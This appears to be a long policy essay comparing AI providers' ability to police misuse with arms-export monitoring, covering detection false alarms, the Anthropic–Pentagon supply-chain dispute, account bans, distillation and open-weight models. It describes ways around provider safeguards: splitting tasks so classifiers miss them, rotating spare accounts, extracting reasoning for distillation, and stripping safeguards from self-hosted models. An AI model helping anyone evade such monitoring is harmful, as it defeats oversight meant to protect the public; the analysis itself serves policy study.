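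If a customer uses Claude both directly and through Amazon, Anthropic and Amazon may each have only part of the evidence. How much Amazon keeps also varies by model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Amazon stores all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. If a customer of those OpenAI models splits a task so that no part looks suspicious, Amazon may have no records from which to reconstruct it.

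A customer's software can also hide the purpose unintentionally. A hospital's program might remove patients' names and medical histories before it sends a question about a drug overdose. This protects the patients' privacy, but the provider receives only a question about a lethal dose and has to guess why somebody is asking.

### False alarms when misuse is rare

Even a provider that kept everything would struggle to find a few harmful customers among millions of harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 customer in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of harmful customers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

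If 100 of a provider's million customers are harmful, and its detector catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 9,999 harmless customers. That is about 105 false alarms for each harmful customer caught, so a flagged customer has less than a 1% chance of being harmful.

A flag multiplies the odds that a customer is harmful by the ratio of the flagging rate for harmful customers to the rate for harmless ones. Here that ratio is 95% divided by 1%, or 95, so a flag raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 95:9,999, or about 1:105. The flag is strong evidence, but harmful customers are so rare that a flagged customer is still far more likely to be harmless.

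Good test results can therefore be misleading. Judging by the scores they report, Isak and Dressman's system was right about 95% of the time when it flagged a user. But they tested it on a balanced mix of harmful and harmless cases, and in real traffic most of the users it flagged would be innocent. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. In the illustration, a 10% rate would produce at least 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

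The 1% in the illustration is also per customer, not per request. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of requests, an honest customer who sent 100 unrelated requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. A provider that banned people after a single flag would soon lose most of its regular customers.

Account history can considerably increase the share of flagged customers who are actually harmful. Suppose that half of the harmful customers, but only 1% of the harmless ones, share a payment card or internet connection with an account the provider has already banned. If investigators pursue only flagged customers who also have this link, they are left with about 48 harmful customers and 100 harmless ones, a manageable two false alarms for each true one. But they also drop half of the harmful customers the detector had caught.

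The calculation assumes that the two signals are unrelated among harmless customers, which may not be true. An honest virologist who uses Claude through a reseller could easily show both.

Knowing which institution a customer belongs to changes the odds before the detector even runs. The table applies the same detector to a million customers from each of three invented groups:

| Group | Harmful customers | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
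|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All customers (1 in 10,000 harmful) | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Staff of institutions with a suspected weapons programme (1 in 100) | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 1 |
| Verified staff of well-regulated laboratories (1 in 100,000) | 10 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1,053 |

An honest person has the same 1% chance of being falsely flagged in all three groups, but how seriously the provider should take a flag depends on the group. A flag on someone at a suspect institution has roughly even odds of being correct, which would justify an investigation but is far from proof. A flag on someone at a well-regulated laboratory is almost certainly a mistake, so the provider might reasonably ask the user about it before closing the account.

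Nobody outside the companies knows the real proportions, and the companies may not know them either. Most of the research that Anthropic linked to adversarial state institutions was ordinary civilian science, so a provider that treated everyone at such institutions as a weapons scientist would usually be wrong.

### Scientific intent and surveillance

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that in highly technical fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It argues that providers also need to retain some data and have information about the customer's account and institution, and that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

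The first part of this argument is convincing. A classifier strict enough to stop the venom research would also have stopped a company developing painkillers by the same methods. If the researchers and the company sent identical requests, no amount of training would enable the classifier to tell them apart.

It is less clear how much identity checks would reveal about purpose. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. They could have shown genuine credentials and described their work honestly, and a provider would still have misunderstood its purpose. An institution's reputation may be better evidence than a scientist's own explanation, but a bad reputation also counts against honest people who work there.

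Critics object to the power this gives the companies. The research firm Forrester complained in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that Anthropic was defining acceptable risk for research and security teams around the world without any real public governance. It also pointed out that the 30-day rule overrode zero-retention agreements that businesses had already negotiated.

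Surveillance is another concern. Gizmodo drew attention to OpenAI's use of personal data, including prompts, to police misuse. OpenAI says it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges to avoid disrupting everyday users. That should reduce false alarms, but it also means following what people do over time, which worries privacy advocates.

Anthropic notes in its own report that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to Claude, and that providers can learn things about dangerous research that governments don't know. It presents this as an opportunity for early warning and, in the most extreme cases, law enforcement. Most people would want such a warning if an engineered virus were about to escape from a laboratory. But a scientist who knows that a foreign company may pass on unpublished work has a good reason to avoid its models, even if the work is harmless.

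Stricter identity rules would also most burden researchers who can't easily prove they belong to a trusted institution, such as independent scientists and people at small universities. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases because identifying them or their laboratories could expose them to harm. Nothing Anthropic has published rules out the possibility that the venom researcher was looking for a new painkiller, and if so, the ban made that work harder.

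## Can a supplier enforce limits on a government customer?

Most arms buyers are governments, which can keep inspectors out, as Jordan did, and retaliate against a supplier that complains. AI providers now sell to governments too, and two recent disputes show how much providers' power over these customers varies.

The US Defense Department refused to accept two limits on its use of Claude and then excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit, but only after journalists revealed what the unit was doing with them.

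### The two limits on Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. The fullest account of what followed is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

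Claude Gov had a looser usage policy than the public version of Claude. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

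That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department now wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He also repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

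In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

The department publicly denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell as saying that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disagreed over whether a supplier could write such limits into a contract and decide when they applied.

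An Anthropic executive made the dispute worse by asking a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify it as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the question had raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

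Arms exporters routinely ask buyers this sort of question. Anthropic had no other obvious way to find out, and the department treated the question as evidence against the company.

### The supply-chain designation

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that the military needs it.

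Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no law authorised that wider boycott.

The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. The same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

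The department also allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. That was probably realistic for widely used software, but it is a long time to keep products made by a company suspected of planning sabotage.

In arms sales, the supplier penalizes a buyer for breaking a condition. Here the department penalized Anthropic for insisting on one, though Anthropic had not accused the department of breaking it. The department also had other suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the department hours after the government acted against Anthropic.

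### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth's designation relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. The laws look similar but define a supply chain risk differently:

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest kind of conduct covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
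| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Section 3252 applies to covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly arguing over contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining claim, that it could not trust Anthropic, rested largely on the company's public criticism. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, though the department was free to choose another supplier.

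Lin thought the government's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Besides Michael's friendly email, officials had talked with Anthropic in April about working together on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity.

The Washington court had been less sympathetic from the start. In April it declined to pause the designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). At the hearing in May, described in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that did not trust Claude could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

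### Why the majority saw influence as a risk

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law. Katsas began by noting that Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

The majority then took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by the technology industry association CCIA. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates the product to deny the customer a function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what the company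 does, not on its motive.

Anthropic objected that it had no "kill switch" and could not access Claude on the department's systems. The majority answered that the department could not be expected to rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". It would need new versions, and Anthropic would shape the behaviour of each one through training.

The worry has some basis, because a commander might discover a trained refusal only in an unusual situation that nobody had tested. But the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version, and the department decides when to deploy it. Lin found that the government had not explained why those tests would be inadequate.

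One known refusal was also fairly mundane. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem. Lin saw no evidence that the agency suspected malice.

A bigger problem is that the majority's definition could cover every leading AI provider, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The 2018 law also requires the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. But the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining how each contractor used Claude, so this requirement may not restrain a determined Secretary much.

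Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", in a list that includes sabotage, referred to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. According to Bot Mutiny, she warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

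On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), published that day, predicted that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

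### What Anthropic could check

Even without the designation, Anthropic would have struggled to enforce its two limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described them as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after supplying it for the department's systems. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

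Anthropic was therefore in much the same position as an arms exporter after delivery. It was worse off in one respect, because it had no equivalent to a Swiss inspector's ability to ask to see the rifles.

Anthropic could still train a future version to refuse certain tasks, or stop supplying new versions. A trained refusal can work even when the provider never sees the request. But the request might not show that a set of phone records belonged to Americans, or that another program would use Claude's analysis to fire a weapon. Training Claude to refuse every request that looked similar would make it much less useful for lawful intelligence work, and would also be the kind of influence that the majority considered a risk.

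Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the limits. The department understandably disliked this idea. An officer in the middle of an operation can't wait a few weeks for written consent, as an arms buyer usually can when it wants to pass rifles to an ally.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

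According to OpenAI's published description, its agreement lets the Defense Department use its models for all lawful purposes but also includes limits that resemble Anthropic's. These limits rule out using the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of people in the United States.

The contract wording on weapons is narrower than the general promise because it applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. A department can normally rewrite its own policy, although OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed.

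OpenAI also claims more practical control than Anthropic had. It says its models run only in the cloud, with safety systems that OpenAI operates, and that employees with security clearances remain involved. If so, OpenAI could block some requests as they arrive. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei dismissed these systems as "safety theater". He had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI and was hardly neutral, but outsiders cannot check whether the description was fair.

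In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. In April 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the department use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly discourages domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If so, Google's limits are closer to a statement of intent than to an enforceable condition.

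Checking any of these terms on a classified network is difficult because the prompts may be secret, so a provider can't send them to investigators who lack clearances. Employees with clearances might notice a breach, but they need the customer's permission to access the network, and describing the breach publicly could be a crime.

People inside the government are probably best placed to check. The Defense Department's inspector general, who examined the records of missiles sent to Ukraine, could in principle also examine records of prompts. But an inspector general works for the government, and a provider might never learn the result.

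### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had a different problem, because it stored the customer's data on its own servers. In August 2025, The Guardian reported with the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

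They found that the system had been in use since 2022. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

In May 2025, after a first review of its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft reported finding no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. But it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

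After the August article, Microsoft commissioned another review, and its president, Brad Smith, announced the first results on 25 September. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages. They did not read the customer's data, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records supported parts of The Guardian's reporting, including that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

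A supplier can tell from such records that a customer is storing an enormous amount of data, but not that the data consists of phone calls. Microsoft therefore relied on journalists and their sources to learn what the storage was for. Its own privacy promise, more than any technical obstacle, kept it from finding out for itself.

Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. It said it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other business with Israel, including cybersecurity services.

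According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, transferring as much as 8,000 terabytes within days of the August article, and its sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If the report is right, Microsoft cut off the storage more than a month after the unit had emptied it. The unit still lost access to some of Microsoft's AI services and had to move its archive in a hurry, but it could presumably continue the surveillance with another provider.

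Microsoft was nevertheless in a stronger position than Anthropic, because it could switch off the services itself and Israel could not exclude it from the American government's supply chain.

### Who should decide?

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that elected leaders should make military decisions because voters can hold them responsible. Katsas wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a more practical argument. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure the technology will work.

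The argument is strongest once the military depends on a product. If a dispute over the meaning of "mass surveillance" arose during a war, the department could not replace Claude overnight. A supplier could reduce this problem by agreeing to give long notice before withdrawing a service, but it would have to tolerate the disputed use during that period.

Anthropic's supporters reply that suppliers normally choose what they sell, and that a government that dislikes the terms can buy from another supplier. The maker of a model may also know better than the buyer where it fails. The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that existing law does not adequately limit AI surveillance of people in the United States. If that is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

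The US government limits the use of the arms it sells, even to elected governments, and those limits may be stricter than the buyer's own law. The comparison applies to Anthropic only in part, because the US government answers to voters for its foreign policy and a company does not. But these sales show that a government can accept a supplier's conditions without giving up control of its army.

If governments alone decide what limits apply to their use, a provider has nothing to enforce beyond the law, and enforcement is left to courts, legislators and internal auditors. They have powers that no company has, but they also need to learn of violations, and someone under secret surveillance is unlikely to sue over it. American arms monitoring is a discouraging precedent, since officials left many known incidents unresolved and the President can waive penalties for a favoured buyer.

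If suppliers may set conditions, they need a way to discover breaches and a response the customer has accepted in advance. Anthropic had neither on the department's networks. It could only refuse to sell, and the department had other suppliers. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department's many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. A refusal would have been much harder to dismiss if OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same terms.

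## Does keeping the model on a server give providers more control than arms exporters have?

Keeping the model on a server gives providers more control over future use. An AI provider can refuse a customer's next request in seconds, while a government that has delivered a rifle can only refuse to deliver more. But a banned customer may be back within days, keeps everything the model has already produced, and can often find another model that is nearly as good.

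The table compares weapons sales between governments, mainly American ones, with API access to a model such as Claude:

| | Arms exports | API access |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the supplier's hands | The weapon | The answers, but not the model |
| What the supplier sees | Some weapons in storage, at best once a year | Most requests as they arrive, but not what the customer does with the answers |
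| Speed of cut-off | Future deliveries can stop, but delivered weapons still work | Seconds, once the provider decides |
| Cost of re-entry | High for a government, lower for a front company | Often the price of a new account |
| Substitutes | Weapons from other countries | Other providers, and models anyone can download |
| Number of customers | More than 100 governments | Millions of accounts |
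| Legal powers | Licences, criminal law at home, and inspections if the buyer agrees | Contract terms, and reports to the authorities |
| Who checks the supplier | Auditors, inspectors general and legislatures | Hardly anyone outside the company |

The number of customers affects how much control a provider has. GAO counts more than 100 foreign partners that have received American weapons or services, few enough for officials to know each one. The 158 incidents in the US log were also few enough to investigate individually, although the State Department often didn't. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, too many for its staff to examine each one closely, so it has to leave most decisions to automated systems.

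A provider's biggest advantage is that it can alter the product after the sale, whereas an exporter has no such control over a rifle it has already delivered. If people find a way around a model's safeguards, the provider can strengthen those safeguards for every customer at once. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that the developer of a closed model can also ban users or withdraw the model entirely.

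There is some evidence that this advantage matters. Anthropic's September threat report covers about eight months, and only one of its cases, a distillation campaign, involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Fable has stricter safeguards than earlier models. However, the report includes only cases that Anthropic noticed and chose to publish, and Fable was on sale for only part of the period.

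### How much access does a ban take away?

Frequent bans can still achieve little if customers replace their accounts quickly, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Suppose the provider bans an account after *T* days and the customer takes *R* days to replace it. Over many rounds, the customer has access for *T*/(*T* + *R*) of the time. If *T* is 21 days, roughly how long the hackers described earlier used a stolen key, and *R* is 3 days, the customer has access 21/24, or 87.5%, of the time.

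A customer with spare accounts loses access much less often. With three accounts, the customer is cut off only when all three are down at once. Each is down 12.5% of the time, so if the bans are independent, all three are down about 0.2% of the time (0.125³). The customer would hardly notice the bans, even though the provider would be banning one of the accounts every eight days.

Faster detection works well against a single account. If the provider finds the account after one day instead of 21, the customer has access only 25% of the time. A customer with three accounts, though, still has access 58% of the time. To keep that customer out half the time, the provider would have to find each account within about 19 hours.

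Banning linked accounts together has a larger effect. Suppose that finding any one of the three accounts leads the provider to the other two. If the provider has the same chance of finding each account on any given day, and takes 21 days on average to find a particular account, it will find the first of the three after seven days on average. The customer then loses all three for three days, so they have access for seven days out of every ten, or 70% of the time. That is less than they would have had with one account, because each spare account gives the provider another chance to find the whole group.

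Dearer accounts work differently, by making the customer pay more for each day of access. The last column below assumes that every replacement account costs $500:

| Accounts and bans | Share of time with access | Account costs per day of access |
|---|---:|---:|
| One account, found after 21 days | 87.5% | $24 |
| One account, found after 1 day | 25% | $500 |
| Three accounts, each found after 21 days and banned separately | 99.8% | $63 |
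| Three accounts, each found after 1 day and banned separately | 58% | $649 |
| Three accounts, each found after 21 days on average, all banned together | 70% | $214 |
| Three accounts, each found after 1 day on average, all banned together | 10% | $4,500 |

At $20 an account, all these costs would be 25 times lower, and the customer in the first row would pay less than a dollar a day. Identity checks can raise the price and lengthen *R*. If the customer took 21 days to find a stand-in with a passport, a single account would provide access only half of the time.

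Whether the price deters people depends on what the access is worth to them. The romance scammers in Cambodia, whose messages suggested they were making thousands of dollars a day, could easily afford $214, but a student who wants cheap programming help could not. High prices are therefore likely to drive out the least harmful customers first.

The benefit of linked bans is also easily lost. If investigators link two of the accounts but miss the third, the customer has access about 97% of the time. Alibaba's second pool of accounts had much the same effect on a larger scale. Dividing the same work among three accounts may also make each one less conspicuous, which would increase *T*.

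The model measures time, which is a poor guide to harm when attackers work quickly. In one case Anthropic describes, hackers using Claude went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the next morning would have come too late. To prevent the attack, a classifier would have had to block the requests as they arrived.

Arms exporters can keep out a buyer they have cut off more easily than API providers can, at least when the buyer is a government. A country under an embargo can't return under a new identity, though it may get weapons through a front company or a helpful neighbour. For a government, *R* could therefore be years. The US government has made little use of this advantage, because it judged all three violations it reported to Congress too minor to trigger a cut-off.

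### What a ban cannot recall

A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. According to Anthropic, the platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and can write a dossier on any phone number. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes the dossiers.

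Anthropic banned the account, which ended the subscriber's design work with Claude. But the ban did not affect the platform, which runs entirely on local computers with local AI models. Anthropic had no more control over it than an exporter has over rifles that have already reached the wrong user.

After Anthropic banned its accounts, the missile group in Yemen also kept the simulation tools it had already built, which work offline without Claude. But the ban did take away Claude's help with new problems. Before the ban, the group's members had gone back to Claude within hours of an apparently unsuccessful rocket test to find out what went wrong. After the next failure, they would have to manage without it or get access again.

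Bans therefore do the most damage to customers who need the model continuously. The Russian espionage group that spread malware through hotel Wi-Fi used Claude to modify the malware whenever security software detected it. Without a model, the group would have to make these changes by hand and would need more time to respond to each new detection, but the malware already on victims' computers would keep running.

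Arms exporters have similar leverage over complicated weapons. A fighter jet needs spare parts throughout its life, so an exporter can eventually ground it by refusing to supply them. A rifle can work for decades without the manufacturer's help. The Malian platform is more like the rifle, although software also needs occasional repairs.

Distillation can give the customer a more lasting benefit than a finished program because it helps train the customer's own model. In its campaign, Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says Alibaba then used the transcripts to help train three generations of its Qwen models. Banning Alibaba's accounts kept it from collecting more transcripts through them, but could not remove what the Qwen models had already learned.

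Anthropic's own experiments suggest that distillation can spread dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the answers used to train it contain little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the new model. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress these dangers, but it is plausible that a model that gets better at reasoning in general also gets better at reasoning about viruses.

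A distilled model can spread further than a diverted weapon, because the company that made it can copy it as often as it likes or publish it for everyone. But distillation usually captures only part of the original model's ability, and it requires a great many of that model's answers and a lot of computing power to train on them.

A provider can make its answers less useful for training before it sends them. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning, not the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had often done to extract Claude's reasoning. Against a customer with thousands of accounts, these measures seem more promising than bans, because Anthropic doesn't have to identify the distiller's accounts first. The editing restriction doesn't cover existing accounts, though.

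### Open models and less strict providers

A customer may not need to return if another model meets its needs. The virology platform used more permissive models for the questions Claude would refuse, and Zhipu replaced Fable with models it considered less protected. The providers of those models could still close an account, but the developer of an open-weight model has no account to close, because anyone can download the model and run it.

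AISI points out that the loss of control is permanent. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that the developer can't monitor. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, notes that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist prompt attacks well. The Malian platform's local models show that self-hosting is already practical for a government agency.

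By most measures, the best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average gap in general ability at four months, based on models released between January and May 2026.

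Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and concludes that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. It also notes that researchers often run open models through outside companies, and that the lag will look too large if those companies set the models up badly.

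In hacking, open models trail closed ones by somewhat more than Raschka's general figure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, with earlier closed models. AISI found a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

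Price is unlikely to deter anyone from using open models. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

These gaps matter only for harms that need the best available model. Weaker models can write scam messages and propaganda, so a ban from Claude probably does little more to an ordinary scammer than make them switch models. Open models are also capable of some serious attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from a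 person who merely opened a malicious web page.

On harder attacks, however, open models still trail the leading closed ones. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, similarly found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's leading model in July, performed significantly below the newest closed models.

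Keeping the strongest models on a server gives defenders time to prepare for cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Within about five months, GLM-5.3 offered comparable help in building attacks. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

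Five months is useful if software companies fix the flaws and their customers install the fixes. But publishing a fix can also reveal where to look for the flaw, as it did for the model in the Firefox experiment.

Delay helps less when defenders have no quick remedy. A company can often repair its software within weeks, but developing a vaccine against an altered virus and giving it to enough people usually takes far longer. It is also less clear how far open models trail closed ones in biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

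Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

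Arms buyers have substitutes too, since a government that can't buy Swiss rifles can try other exporters. But the next exporter may also ask for a certificate, and it has to supply every rifle the buyer wants. Someone who downloads a model needs no certificate and can make further copies themselves, although running a large model takes powerful computers. A single provider's bans therefore protect the public mainly while its model is clearly better than any less protected model.

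### Who loses money when a supplier enforces its rules?

An arms exporter that cuts off a recipient often loses more than a sale. GAO explains that US presidents have used arms transfers to support important partners and to build other countries' ability to fight terrorism. Cutting off a partner may undermine those goals, which helps explain why US officials kept approving large sales to recipients they were investigating.

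Exporters do sometimes halt sales despite the cost. Switzerland froze arms exports to Qatar, but only for six months, and it later relaxed its export rules partly to help its arms industry.

An AI provider usually has less at stake in any one account than an arms exporter has in any one buyer. Closing the Malian consultant's subscription cost Anthropic almost nothing. Strict enforcement becomes expensive when losses add up across accounts, which Anthropic estimated at 5% to 7% of its revenue, and when it affects large customers. A cloud company or big business that objects to monitoring has some of the bargaining power of an ally that buys fighter jets.

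Competition from open models increases that power. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that helped Anthropic reach annualised revenue of more than $65 billion. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model on a common index, at 60% of the price. A business that finds Anthropic's checks annoying can therefore leave more easily than it could a year earlier.

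Anthropic's record is mixed. Its retreat on data retention may have been a sensible compromise, but it shows that customers can influence how closely Anthropic monitors them. However, Anthropic kept its two limits on military use at the risk of losing the Pentagon's business, and its ban on Chinese-owned companies must have turned away some legitimate customers.

Anthropic's campaign against distillation is weaker evidence that it is willing to lose money. Alibaba and Moonshot were using Claude to build competing products, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to shut them out even if they paid for every request. An arms manufacturer has a similar interest in stopping a buyer from copying its missile. Neither case is strong evidence of what a supplier will do when a profitable customer harms other people but not the supplier.

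Microsoft's dealings with Israel's Unit 8200 are closer to that test. The unit was a valuable customer, and the people under surveillance were not Microsoft's customers. Microsoft acted only after the surveillance became public, and then only in part. An arms exporter would probably have treated an important buyer similarly.

### Can requests be compared with weapons?

An inspector can usually find out whether a rifle is where it should be by asking to see it and checking its serial number. Misuse of an AI model is harder to define, and two experts could read the same conversation about snake venom and disagree about whether it qualifies. Any count of bad requests depends on who does the counting, so one could argue that providers can learn little from arms monitoring.

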